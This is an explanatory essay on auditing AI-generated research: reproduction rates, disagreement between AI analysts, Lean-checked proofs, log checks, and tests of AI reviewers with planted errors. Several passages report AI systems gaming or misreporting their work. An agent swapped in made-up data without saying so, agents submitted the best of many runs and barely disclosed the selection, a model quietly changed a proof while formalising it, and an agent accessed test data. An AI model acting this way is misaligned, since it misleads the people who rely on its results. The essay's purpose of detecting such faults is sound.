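CORE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark, tested whether AI agents could reproduce published results from the papers' own code and data. Agents can now often do this, and missing materials seem to be a bigger obstacle than the agents' skill. In Gao and Xiao's finance study, agents reproduced the main estimate for 15 of the 18 papers for which they found the authors' data or code, but for only 113 of the 287 papers without such materials. An estimate counted as reproduced if it had the published sign, a p-value of at most 0.10 and a size reasonably close to the published one.

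Most of the failures probably began with the sample. In 87% of the failed reproductions where the agents could compare the number of observations, it differed from the published number by more than 1%. An auditor should therefore compare these counts before the estimates.

In a smaller study, *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) reproduced the headline estimates of all ten management papers they assessed. They had selected papers that came with the data and enough code or documentation to make this possible, so the success rate doesn't apply to papers in general.

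Human reanalysts don't always recover the original number either. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), their reanalyses came within a strict tolerance of the original effect in 28% of 82 studies.

### Competent analysts, different answers

Repeating an analysis can give a different answer even when nobody has made a mistake. For example, 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty found a statistically significant effect and nine did not.

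AI analysts also reach different results, even when they run the same model with the same instructions. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) gave six models the same task in 480 runs. The models had to combine records of government appointments in New Brunswick, identify reappointments and estimate the slope of the reappointment rate against the number of appointments. Runs with identical settings could produce slopes that differed in size and sign. Most of the slopes were statistically indistinguishable from zero, as in the human analysis, so a change of sign often meant little.

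The differences usually arose while the models were preparing the data. For example, sorting tied records differently changed which appointment counted as the first. The models could not see their code's output and revise the code, so agents that can do both might vary less.

Gao and Xiao gave 150 Claude agents ten years of trading data for a large US stock fund and asked them six questions. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found that it grew 6.1% a year, while agents that measured it in shares found that it fell 4.6%. This choice explained 95% of the variation between agents. Both answers can be correct because they describe different quantities, and a more precise question would have removed most of the disagreement.

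The question about market efficiency is harder to settle. Among agents that used autocorrelation (how far one price change predicts the next), those that ignored its sign found a median trend of +1.6% a year, and those that kept the sign found −0.6%. The choice of measure also depended on the model, as 87% of the agents running Claude Sonnet chose autocorrelation, while every agent running Claude Opus chose a different measure. None of the 150 agents used an estimation method that 58% of human teams had chosen in an earlier study, although the wording of the instructions may have steered them away from it. Close agreement between AI analysts can therefore reflect a shared habit, much like the shared errors described earlier.

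After the agents reviewed one another's work in writing, 42% changed their measure, but the spread of estimates barely moved. Showing them the five top-rated reports narrowed the spread by 80–99% among agents that converged on the same kind of measure, apparently through imitation. On trading volume, 87% of the agents that had counted dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars.

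This variation also makes it easy to rerun an analysis until the desired result appears and publish only that result. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) found that changing the model or the persona in the prompt shifted the results, even among analyses that a judge had approved. The auditor should ask how many runs there were and choose the alternative analyses before seeing any of their results.

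### Reporting a range

A multiverse analysis estimates a result under many combinations of defensible choices. Gao and Xiao's finance study did this for 324 papers based on 13 natural experiments, events such as a change in trading rules that affected some firms and not others. For each paper, one agent listed the choices behind the main estimate and the options for each choice. The median paper had 26 choices and 215 options.

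A second agent rated every option valid, questionable or invalid. It selected the four to eight choices that seemed most important, combined their valid and questionable options in every possible way and held the other choices fixed. It also chose the statistical test before any agent had estimated an alternative. The median paper had 192 specifications, each a complete way of doing the analysis, and the study estimated 62,409 in total.

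A specification supported a paper's claim if its estimate had the published sign and a p-value below 0.10. On average, 25% of a paper's specifications supported its claim, and the median was 15%. For 23% of the claims, no specification provided support. More specifications, 68% on average, had the published sign.

These figures don't mean that three quarters of the findings are false. The agents reproduced only 42% of the main estimates, so many of the alternatives started from data that differed from the original data. Average support was 41% for reproduced claims and 14% for the others. A true effect can also lose significance if an option adds noise. The study also has its own errors. After its internal audits, 108 serious audit findings remained open across 69 papers, although the agents had resolved all the critical ones.

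The analysis is more useful for finding which choice a claim depends on. In 16% of the papers, changing a single choice could reduce the share of specifications that supported the claim from half or more to a tenth or less.

An auditor can do the same on a much smaller scale. For the invented report, suppose the auditor lists two comparison groups, two temperature adjustments and three baseline periods before running anything. That makes 12 specifications:

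| Comparison group | Specifications | Estimated saving, in percentage points | Margin of error excludes zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All homes without a subsidy | 6 | 5 to 8 | 6 of 6 |
| Homes whose owners applied later | 6 | 1 to 4 | 2 of 6 |

The audit record could then read: "All 12 analyses show a saving, from 1 to 8 percentage points. The size of the saving depends mainly on the comparison group. The reported 12% is outside this range because the report attributes the whole fall in gas use to the subsidy." If the auditor thinks later applicants are the fairer comparison, since they also wanted insulation, the record should give that reason and put the range from that comparison first. Averaging all 12 results would hide their most important disagreement, which comes from the choice of comparison group.

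The share of specifications that support a claim is not the probability that the claim is true. Gao and Xiao note that their measure counts each specification once, even if it is very similar to others. Adding six more baseline periods to the invented grid would change the share without adding much evidence.

The code for the alternative analyses also needs checking. In the study of ten management papers, one agent called an invalid procedure a randomization test, and another built a placebo test (one that should find no effect) that was contaminated by the real effect. A reviewing agent caught both errors, which would otherwise have produced plausible numbers. The full analysis cost $28–96 per paper and took two to five hours of agent time. In another study, human replication teams had the authors' data and code and spent an average of 13 active days on each article.

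### What a formal proof settles

In mathematics, a computer can check whether a conclusion follows. An author or an AI system writes the theorem and its proof in the formal language of a proof assistant such as Lean. Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and results it has already accepted. An auditor should compile the proof independently and check that it contains no extra axioms and doesn't use "sorry", the keyword that lets an author skip a step.

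Lean checks only the formal version. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement is the theorem in the text, and that the formal proof matches the written one.

The first of these problems arose with OpenAI's claim to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, exists in a rigorous mathematical sense. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the original formal theorem was slightly too weak to show that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. Their committee of five physicists wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes the committee as saying it did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

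In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrate the second problem with a school-level example. They gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, with a wrong proof that factorises it as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change. Lean accepted the result, so the theorem was verified even though the written proof was still wrong.

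Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One bound in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result requires five and is therefore weaker. Another bound differs in both statement and argument. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks that the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. A report that relies on the theorem can cite the Lean proof, but one that borrows an intermediate bound from the paper needs a separate check of that bound.

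### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalisation.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. The company also revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Infobae's November article credits outside experts with finding the problem, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found it.

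Independent mathematicians have been slower to confirm the results, and nobody appears to have published a count of how many they have confirmed or refuted. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts related to his field, found seven relevant and noted that only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

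Even a formalised result may remain hard to use. The release includes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major open problem about the limits of efficient computation. The day after the release, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that this proof had a Lean certificate, but that humans apparently understood almost none of the new proofs yet. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), an outside study of 38 of the families, still lists independent verification as future work.

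Another set of OpenAI preprints, which may overlap with this release, suggests that errors in the written proofs are common but often repairable. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that a checking system called OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main conclusions still held after revision. OSVerify also found an error that invalidated the proof in a separate AI-assisted manuscript. Three earlier reviews of that manuscript by ChatGPT and Codex had found nothing.

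An auditor who finds one of these results in a report should record separately whether the Lean proof compiles, whether a mathematician has confirmed that its statement matches the claim, and whether anyone has checked the written proof. If there is no Lean proof and no outside review, the auditor should mark the result "not yet verified".

### When a repeat is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that a result is wrong in a way that would change the decision, d the chance that a repeat would expose the error, and L the loss from acting on it. If a sound result always passes, a repeat that costs C is worth doing when

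p × d × L > C

Suppose that the government would waste €10 million by extending the invented subsidy on the strength of a wrong headline, and that the headline has a 20% chance of being wrong. The other inputs are also invented:

| Repeat | Chance of exposing the error | Expected loss avoided | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same code, clean environment | 5% | €100,000 | €200 |
| Same code, new seeds | 1% | €20,000 | €200 |
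| Analysis written anew, 12 specifications | 40% | €800,000 | €5,000 |
| New readings from another region | 60% | €1,200,000 | €400,000 |

All four pass, but the auditor should do the cheap ones first, because an early failure may make the expensive one unnecessary. If the new analysis supports the headline, the chance of error falls from 20% to about 13%. Collecting new readings would then avoid an expected loss of about €780,000, which is still more than the readings would cost, as long as they could expose the errors that the new analysis missed.

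Most claims in the report don't justify this much work. If a background figure has a 5% chance of being wrong and the mistake would cost €2,000, even a perfect check is worth at most €100. And if the government would extend the subsidy whatever the new readings showed, L is zero, and collecting them can't improve the decision.

C should also include delay. Waiting another winter for new readings could leave thousands of homes without insulation. The ministry could instead extend the subsidy in one region first and collect the readings there.

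## Checking what was done and what was left out

Twenty claims in the invented insulation report describe what the system did, such as "we ran five seeds" or "we screened 200 papers". Re-derivation can't settle these claims. A later session can run five seeds or screen 200 papers, but that doesn't show that the first system did so. And if the later session gets a different result, the first system may still have done what it claimed. The evidence has to come from the original run's logs, timestamps, code history and raw outputs.

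### From the sentence to the log entry

Suppose that page 38 of the invented report contains this sentence:

> We repeated the analysis on five random samples of 500 homes, each drawn with a different seed. Gas use fell in every sample, by between 11.1% and 13.0%.

The auditor starts by listing the conditions: five runs, different random samples, 500 homes in each, the same analysis every time, and a range that covers all the results. The next step is to find every run of the sampling script in the log, including runs that don't match the report. The invented log has seven:

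| Started | Seed | Code version | Outcome | Fall in gas use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14:02 | 1 | a41f | Finished | 12.4% |
| 14:06 | 2 | a41f | Finished | 11.1% |
| 14:10 | 3 | a41f | Crashed | – |
| 14:21 | 3 | b07c | Finished | 13.0% |
| 14:25 | 4 | b07c | Finished | 8.6% |
| 14:29 | 5 | b07c | Finished | 11.6% |
| 14:33 | 6 | b07c | Finished | 12.7% |

Each finished run should have left a result file with the same percentage and a plausible timestamp. The auditor should also check that the lists of sampled homes differ, as they do here, because a script can accept a seed and then ignore it, which would put the same 500 homes in every "random" sample.

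The code changed after the crash, so the auditor compares the two versions line by line. The only change in the new version, b07c, is that it reads the meter file in smaller pieces, which doesn't affect the result. If it had also changed the exclusion rule, the first two runs and the last four would be different analyses.

Finally, the auditor checks the number of runs. Six finished, but the report mentions only five. The missing run, which used seed 4, showed a fall of 8.6%. The other five match the reported range, but the missing run makes "in every sample" false, so the auditor records the claim as contradicted. An auditor who only looked for five matching runs would have passed the claim.

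An auditor checking the claim "We screened 200 papers" needs the search queries, the list of papers they returned and a recorded decision on each paper. If the log lists 200 titles but only 34 opened pages, the system screened titles, and the report should say "titles" instead of "papers". A record of an opened page shows only that the text entered the model's context, and the model may not have used it.

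An auditor can use an agent's code history to see what it tried before its final result. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) describes an agent that was trying to make a language model better at following instructions. The agent saved each of its 15 experiments in Git, a system that records successive versions of files, with a note on what it had changed and why. One early version scored 0.52 on a test with 50 prompts, against 0.47 for the original model. The standard error was 0.07, so the gain could easily have been chance. After the agent switched to the full test of 541 prompts, it concluded that its training had made the model worse.

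Records can also be wrong, because an agent that can write to the project folder can write the logs itself. Song had to exclude a run because nobody could confirm that its recorded findings were the model's real output. The best records are ones the agent has no permission to change, such as the hosting platform's list of commands or the model provider's usage data. Dates in a Git history are weaker evidence because they come from the clock of the computer that made the commit, and a user can set them by hand.

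*Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing* (Zhou and Yu, 2026) shows that checking what was done can be difficult even for people who work hard at it. Zhou and Yu wanted to establish the point after which their observations would count as planned in advance. For one of the events that determined this point, the only evidence was a lightweight Git tag, which doesn't store its creation time. Their rules didn't allow an estimate, so they didn't settle the starting point until two reviews later. They also found that someone could change one byte in the newest entry of a record and two automatic audits would still pass.

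If no record of a step survives, the right verdict is "no record". The system may have done the work and saved nothing.

### What logs and code add

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four methodological faults. They invented a task that no model could have seen in training, in which a hidden rule determines which strings of coloured shapes are acceptable.

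The first fault is choosing easy benchmarks (standard test datasets). Each system could pick 4 of 20 datasets. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four on the list, regardless of difficulty. The AI Scientist v2 chose datasets from the easiest of five difficulty levels 18% of the time when it saw no earlier results, and 47% of the time when the prompt included the best previous score for each dataset.

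To test for leakage of the test data into training, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the labels, so that a method that used the data properly should score about 80% or 70% at best. The AI Scientist v2 reported 97–100% in four of its 20 runs. It had replaced the supplied dataset with a smaller sample or data it had made up, rather than training on the test data, and the finished papers sometimes didn't mention the replacement.

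Luo and colleagues found no evidence of the third fault, which is reporting only the flattering metric. Instead, the choice of metric was arbitrary. Agent Laboratory reported only the shape-based score in all 20 runs where the prompt listed that score first, and usually reported both scores when the prompt listed the colour-based score first.

The fourth fault is selecting results by their test scores, and the evidence is strongest for this one. The researchers took five candidate experiments from each project and reversed their test scores, so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never selected that candidate before the swap, but selected it in 49% of trials afterwards. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%.

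Luo and colleagues then tested whether an auditor could detect these faults. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the fault, and gave a Gemini 2.5 Flash model either each project's paper alone or the paper with its logs and code.

| Fault | Paper alone: recall | Paper alone: false alarms | With logs and code: recall | With logs and code: false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
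| Choice of benchmark | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Leakage of test data | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misuse of metrics | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection by test score | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| Overall | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

With the paper alone, the auditor was right 51% of the time, about the same as chance. Adding the logs and code raised accuracy to 74% and F1 from 48% to 75%. The study compared only these two conditions, so its results don't show how much of the gain came from the logs and how much from the code.

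A false-alarm rate of 30% is still high. Half of the test projects had the fault, but if only 10 in 100 had it, more than three quarters of the auditor's flags would be wrong. The researchers also inserted some faults by hand and edited the logs to match, so those faults always left a trace for the auditor to find. A newer model would probably do better, but it couldn't find a step that the logs never recorded.

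Queen and colleagues built the research system DiscoveryAgent to keep more of these traces. For every query, it saves a checkpoint containing the query, the resulting report and a snapshot of any code. Audit agents, which take no part in the research, can open any checkpoint, trace a claim or repeat an analysis. When the researchers altered some of the system's claims, an auditor found the errors with an F1 of 96.5%. They report that the auditor detected errors at a higher rate in DiscoveryAgent's work than in work from earlier AI research systems.

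That score comes from a fairly easy test, because the researchers changed the claims while the records still contained the truth. It measures how well the auditor compares a claim with its record, not whether the auditor would recognise bad research that was accurately recorded. In a separate study, scientists working with audit agents found 14 times as many valid errors as scientists who reviewed the work by hand. A ratio like this can be large just because the manual reviewers found very few errors, so it is a poor guide to how many remained.

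One error found in actual use is more persuasive because nobody had planted it. The audit agents found that DiscoveryAgent had accessed test data while developing a model. The researchers identified the round when this happened, went back to an earlier checkpoint, blocked the access and repeated the affected work. Without the checkpoints, they might have had to discard the whole project.

### The best of twenty equal runs

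A report that gives only the best of many results can mislead even if all its numbers are correct. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test by the research organisation Epoch AI. Agents had to discover a machine-learning technique that improved results as much as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The technique in that paper trains a model on its own past mistakes. The agents' best efforts achieved 15% of its gains, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

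According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, who draw on Owen's (2026) longer report of the same name, the agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. They mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show they were aware of it. Little of the claimed improvement remained after the evaluators removed the selection that the task didn't allow. These are early results from a comparison with one human technique, so they don't show how often agents do this elsewhere.

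A short calculation shows where such a gain comes from. Suppose that an agent trains the same model 20 times. Its true accuracy is always 50%, but chance moves each measured result up or down, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The best of 20 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected best result is

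50% + 1.87 × 1 point ≈ 51.9%

The agent seems to have gained almost two points compared with a single run of an equally good baseline. The chance that at least one of the 20 runs scores more than a point above the true value is 1 − 0.841^20, or about 97%. A 21st run would have a 1 in 21 chance of beating the other 20, because each of the 21 is equally likely to be the best.

Choosing the best run separately for each dataset makes this worse. If the agent tests each run on five datasets and chance affects them independently, the luck partly averages out, and the best average score would exceed the true value by about 1.87/√5, or 0.84 points. If the agent instead takes the best run for each dataset, each score would be about 1.87 points too high, and so would their average.

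The remedy is to run the winning settings again and report the new results. *A Multi-Agent LLM System for Automated Tuning of Specialized Neural Network Models* (2026) did this for two networks that AI agents had designed to solve a physics equation, training each ten more times. One network's original error was lower than in any of its ten repeats, while the other's was close to its later average. An ordinary run has only a 1 in 11 chance of beating all ten repeats, so selection is the likelier explanation for the first network's low original error. Both networks still averaged more than a hundred times the baseline's accuracy on this measure, so the gain was real even if selection exaggerated it.

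Picking the best attempt is legitimate when the user wants a product rather than a measurement. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents, a few attempts are enough to choose a good piece of software if someone first checks whether each attempt followed the rules, but ranking the agents takes tens of runs.

Selection among methods is harder to detect than selection among repeats. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) gave AI agents different personas and had them analyse the same data. The agents often reached opposite conclusions, which tended to match their personas' beliefs. Even so, 86% of their reports passed an AI review of the methods, and 78% were passed by a majority of human experts. A reviewer who sees only one finished report can't tell how many other analyses the agent tried or could have tried. The log can show which ones it tried,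 and a multiverse analysis helps show which others it could have tried.

### Searching for evidence that the report left out

Logs also can't reveal a study that the system never found. To look for one, the auditor gives a fresh session only the question and asks it to list the evidence on both sides. For the invented report, the instructions could be:

> List the strongest evidence that home-insulation subsidies reduce gas use, and the strongest evidence that they have little or no effect. For each item, give the source, the size of the effect and any reason to doubt it.

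The session should use only sources available on the day the system finished the report, since the system can't have omitted a study that didn't exist yet. The auditor saves the list before comparing it with the report, for the same reason as in a re-derivation.

Suppose that the session lists 14 studies and that the invented report cites 8 of them. The auditor looks up the other 6 in the log:

| What the log contains | Studies | What the auditor does |
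| --- | --- | --- |
| The system opened the study but did not cite it | 2 | Look for a recorded reason |
| The study appeared in search results but the system did not open it | 1 | Read it and judge whether it matters |
| No trace of the study | 3 | Read the studies and repeat the search with better terms |

One of the two studies the system opened found that a neighbouring region's subsidy reduced gas use by only 3%. If the notes show that the system rejected the study because most homes there use oil, the omission may be reasonable, though the report should probably give that reason. If the notes contain no reason, the auditor records an omission relevant to the headline claim. The auditor should also compare how the report and the new list describe the 8 studies they share, because a report can cite an unfavourable study and still leave out its main finding.

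None of the studies described here measured how many omissions this kind of search catches, and it will certainly miss some. The two sessions may use the same search engine and similar queries, so both can miss a paper in another language or behind a paywall. Neither can find a trial that nobody published, and researchers are less likely to publish disappointing results. The search also doesn't cover evidence inside the project, such as the 8.6% run above. Both the search and a check of the records can miss the absence of a caveat, as when all of Queen and colleagues' auditors overlooked a deleted warning.

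Asking for both sides can also mislead, because a session that has to fill two columns may put a weak blog post opposite ten good studies. The auditor should therefore judge each missing item by whether it would change a conclusion, instead of counting items.

### Building reports to be audited

All this is much easier if the system keeps the right records while it works. Rasheed and colleagues argue that developers should design research systems for this and measure the result. They propose four measures, which an auditor could apply to the invented report like this:

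| Measure | Question for the auditor | Invented result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Provenance coverage | How many claims have a link to specific evidence? | 340 of 400 |
| Provenance soundness | How many of those links lead to evidence that supports the claim? | 44 of 50 checked |
| Contradiction transparency | How many known conflicts in the evidence does the report disclose? | 2 of 5 |
| Audit effort | How long does it take to check a claim? | 3 minutes on average |

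The measures work best together. A system can reach full coverage by attaching a link to every sentence, but soundness will fall if the links are poor. A report can also score well on coverage and soundness while omitting every study that contradicts it. Audit effort determines whether anyone will check the claims. At 3 minutes a claim, the 400 claims would take 20 hours instead of the 100 estimated earlier.

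An ordinary activity log isn't enough for this check because it records which pages the system opened and what code it ran, but not which passage supports which sentence. Rasheed and colleagues also reject the idea that a report is auditable because someone could run the system again. The model may make different choices the second time, and the log doesn't capture the choices it made the first time. This argument is convincing for searches and interpretations, but less so for a saved program with a fixed seed. Such a program should return the same number on every run, so rerunning it is often the quickest way to check that number.

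Zhou and Yu describe a strict version of such record-keeping. A script assembles the text from registered sources, so nobody types a reported number by hand. Each important file gets a hash, a short code that is calculated from the file's contents and changes if anyone alters them. Corrections go into a separate list, and the old entries stay. Another program marks the sentences that need evidence, so the writers can't improve their coverage by leaving difficult claims out of the count.

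In the project that Zhou and Yu observed, a test planned in advance failed, and the researchers then stopped the work, as the project's own rules required. That is a good sign, since the researchers had a reason to explain the failure away. But Zhou and Yu were observing their own laboratory, had no comparison group, and don't claim that the records improved the research. They expect AI to make record-keeping easy enough for ordinary use, but they haven't measured this.

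The main objection to relying on these measures is that complete and consistent records can still contain a wrong result. In Dong's test packages, the same wrong value appeared in the log, the result file and the report. The invented report could disclose all six samples, link every claim to its evidence and score full marks on all four measures, yet still be wrong to credit the subsidy with the whole 12% fall in gas use, because gas use also fell by 5% in homes that never received the subsidy.

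## Measuring how much the audit itself misses

When an audit finds no errors, the report may be sound or the checker may be poor, since a program that approved every claim would also find none. A clean result therefore means little without the checker's recall, which is the share of unsupported claims it catches, and a flag means little without its false-alarm rate. Neither rate can be calculated from the audit alone, because nobody knows which of the checker's verdicts are wrong. To estimate both rates, the auditor has to test the checker on claims already known to be supported or unsupported.

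### Planting known errors

The auditor makes a copy of the report, puts errors into claims that have already passed a careful check, and counts how many the checker finds. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) did this with 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The team planted 357 errors of four types, with subtle, clear and blatant versions of each type. For example, a subtle citation error slightly misquotes a value, while a blatant one reverses the cited paper's conclusion. The AI reviewers also read a clean copy of each paper, which provided a measure of false alarms.

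For the astrophysics papers, the shares of planted errors found were:

| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 18.2% | 79.5% | 75.6% | 72.7% | 61.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.9% | 79.1% | 55.0% | 58.1% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.1% | 57.8% | 45.2% | 35.6% | 37.3% |
| Skepthical | 46.7% | 80.0% | 73.8% | 82.2% | 70.6% |

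Skepthical is the researchers' own system, and it has to open the cited papers. The other three are single models given long, detailed instructions. Gemini found only 11.9% of the errors when given a one-sentence prompt instead.

The planted errors have to match the types that the report is likely to contain. GPT-5.5 found four in five of the wrong numbers but missed more than four in five of the citation errors, so a test that planted only wrong numbers would overstate how many errors it catches. *DeepFact* based its planted errors on mistakes found in real AI-written reports, such as misattributed citations, reversed causes and missing qualifiers.

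The planted errors also need to range from blatant to subtle. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested models on altered legal citations. All of them found most of the easy errors, but in court opinions they caught only 36.5–60.6% of the hard ones, which cited the right case but the wrong passage. For the invented report, the auditor could start from the claim that the subsidy paid half the cost of loft insulation. "Paid the full cost" would be a blatant error, "paid a third" a clear one, and "paid half the cost of loft and wall insulation" a subtle one.

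The auditor next hides the errors among sound claims. Zubeldia and colleagues put no more than four errors in each copy, because a paper full of mistakes would be unrealistic. The auditor also has to decide whether to change a fact in one place or everywhere. In an example from *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), the altered text claims a 2.5× speed-up while the results still give the original 2.25×. A checker can spot that contradiction without opening a source, so to test source checking, the auditor has to change the number throughout the report. As in a re-derivation, the checker must not have access to the list of changes or the original report.

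A flag should count as a hit only if it identifies the planted error and gives a sound reason. In one reading of 110 defective programs, Dong's auditor raised findings about 9 but described the actual failure in only 5 to 7. Using a model to score the flags introduces further mistakes. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's o3 to decide whether a review had found a planted contradiction, and o3 recognised 86.8% of the correct detections. At that rate, a checker with a true recall of 60% would appear to have about 52%. The checker's instructions should also ask for every error. Two of the systems in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) list only their 5–10 most important comments per paper, which limits how many planted errors they can report.

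Findings that match no planted error need to be checked separately. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 caught 59 of 100 errors planted in ten papers and produced 310 findings. Some of the other 250 or so may be false alarms, but others may identify real mistakes in the original papers.

Finally, the auditor removes the altered copy and compares the report to be published with the original file. Without that comparison, errors added for the test could end up in the published report.

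### Why real errors may be harder to find

A checker could flag a planted error because the sentence reads oddly, without testing the claim. When Teo and colleagues asked people to read 50 planted contradictions, the readers found that 34% did not follow coherently from the neighbouring sentences and 8% sounded obviously AI-generated.

Real errors also tend to fit the text around them. If a research system chooses the wrong comparison group, it will probably build its tables, conclusions and summary on that choice. *FLAWS* (2025) tries to imitate this by having a model insert conceptual flaws into existing papers. Each flaw is meant to undermine one of the altered paper's main claims while staying consistent with the surrounding text, and the model does not choose it from a fixed list of error types.

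In Dong's experiments on code, CrossAudit's model blocked 90 of 92 planted defects in eight readings, but only 33 of 110 natural ones. The two sets came from different programming problems, and the natural defects had already survived a set of tests, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from planting. Still, an auditor should treat recall on planted errors as an optimistic estimate.

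*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPOT, a benchmark of 91 real errors from 83 published papers. The papers' authors had acknowledged the errors, usually in a correction or a retraction. The best model, o3, reached 21.1% recall and 6.1% precision, so only about one in 16 of its flags matched a listed error. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 10.1% of the errors and GPT-4.1 found 6.0%.

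Those scores are now mainly of historical interest. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, tested newer systems on 29 errors in equations and proofs from SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of the errors in a single pass. Google's Paper Assistant Tool, which splits a paper into segments and uses more computing on the difficult ones, found 89.7%.

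The improvement is smaller than a comparison with 21.1% suggests. The older figure covers all types of error, including duplicated images. On equations and proofs, o3 had already found 62.6% of the errors at least once in four attempts. Jayaram and colleagues also used a more lenient grader, which accepted any logically equivalent description of an error. The training data for newer models may also mention some of the retractions.

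Jayaram and colleagues do not report precision for this test, but authors who used the tool noticed false alarms. When two conferences offered it to authors, 56% and 65% of survey respondents called its feedback mostly or entirely factual. No published study appears to report a current model's score on all 91 errors under the original rules.

### Raising recall raises false alarms

Dong's study of general-purpose code shows how easily an auditor's recall can change. A small Claude model wrote short Python functions. Dong kept 110 that passed the tests the model had seen but failed hidden ones, and drew 150 from those that passed both. CrossAudit's model then read each function eight times without the hidden tests. In the table, a function counts as flagged if at least one reading flagged it:

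| Arrangement | Defective functions flagged | Correct functions flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One reading | 10.7% | about 4.5% |
| Eight readings | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| Eight readings with one added instruction | 60.9% | 36.7% |

(The 4.5% follows from the study's other figures.) The added instruction told the model to look for behaviour that the visible tests didn't cover.

With each change, the model found more defects, but its flags became weaker evidence that a function was defective. After one reading, the model was about 2.4 times as likely to flag a defective function as a correct one. After eight readings the ratio was 1.9, and with the added instruction it was 1.7. Someone who wants to miss as few defects as possible might accept that, but would have to check the extra flags.

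The rule for counting flags matters as much as the number of readings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised a serious finding about only 4 of the 110 defective functions. When Dong also counted minor findings, the model's recall rose to 59.1%, but the share of correct functions it flagged rose from 3.3% to 34.0%. In four readings, GPT-6 Astra found 32.7% of the defects and flagged 10.7% of the correct functions, so a newer model may offer a better trade-off.

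The test with planted errors should use the same model, prompt, number of readings and counting rule as the audit, and should be repeated whenever the model is updated. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* journals with points that human reviewers had raised. GPT-5.4 had higher precision than the older GPT-5.2 (93.8% against 88.9%) but lower recall (26.6% against 32.3%).

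A checker can miss an error because it lacks the information needed to detect it. After 20 readings by three models, 57 of Dong's defective functions had no flags. Two AI raters judged that in 44 of these, the task description wasn't enough to determine what the hidden tests required. An auditor would create the same problem by planting an error that only an unavailable file could expose, so each planted error must be detectable from the evidence the checker receives.

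### False alarms that turned out to be right

Measuring false alarms requires claims that really are sound. In Dong's test of small result packages, the model flagged 12 of 74 supposedly clean packages, and 8 of those flags were right. Counting all 12 as false alarms gives a rate of 16%. Removing the 8 faulty packages leaves 4 false alarms in 66 packages, or 6%.

Dong had already found one such defect in a pilot test. The report in each package described a run, but the package contained no script to perform it. The model correctly flagged this, and Dong added the script and discarded the pilot results.

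These cases don't mean that most false alarms are right. In a follow-up to the code study, the model flagged 20 of the 150 correct functions. Nine of the flags yielded no usable input. Dong ran the other 11 functions on the inputs named in their flags and compared the output with that of the benchmark's own solution. Two functions gave a different result, and nine gave the same result.

An auditor should read every flag on a supposedly sound claim before counting it as a false alarm. If the flag is right, the auditor has found another error in the report. SPOT counts every finding that isn't on its list of errors as a false alarm. Its 6.1% precision could therefore be too low, although Son and colleagues' case studies suggest that the models rarely found real errors missing from the list.

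### Experts miss errors too

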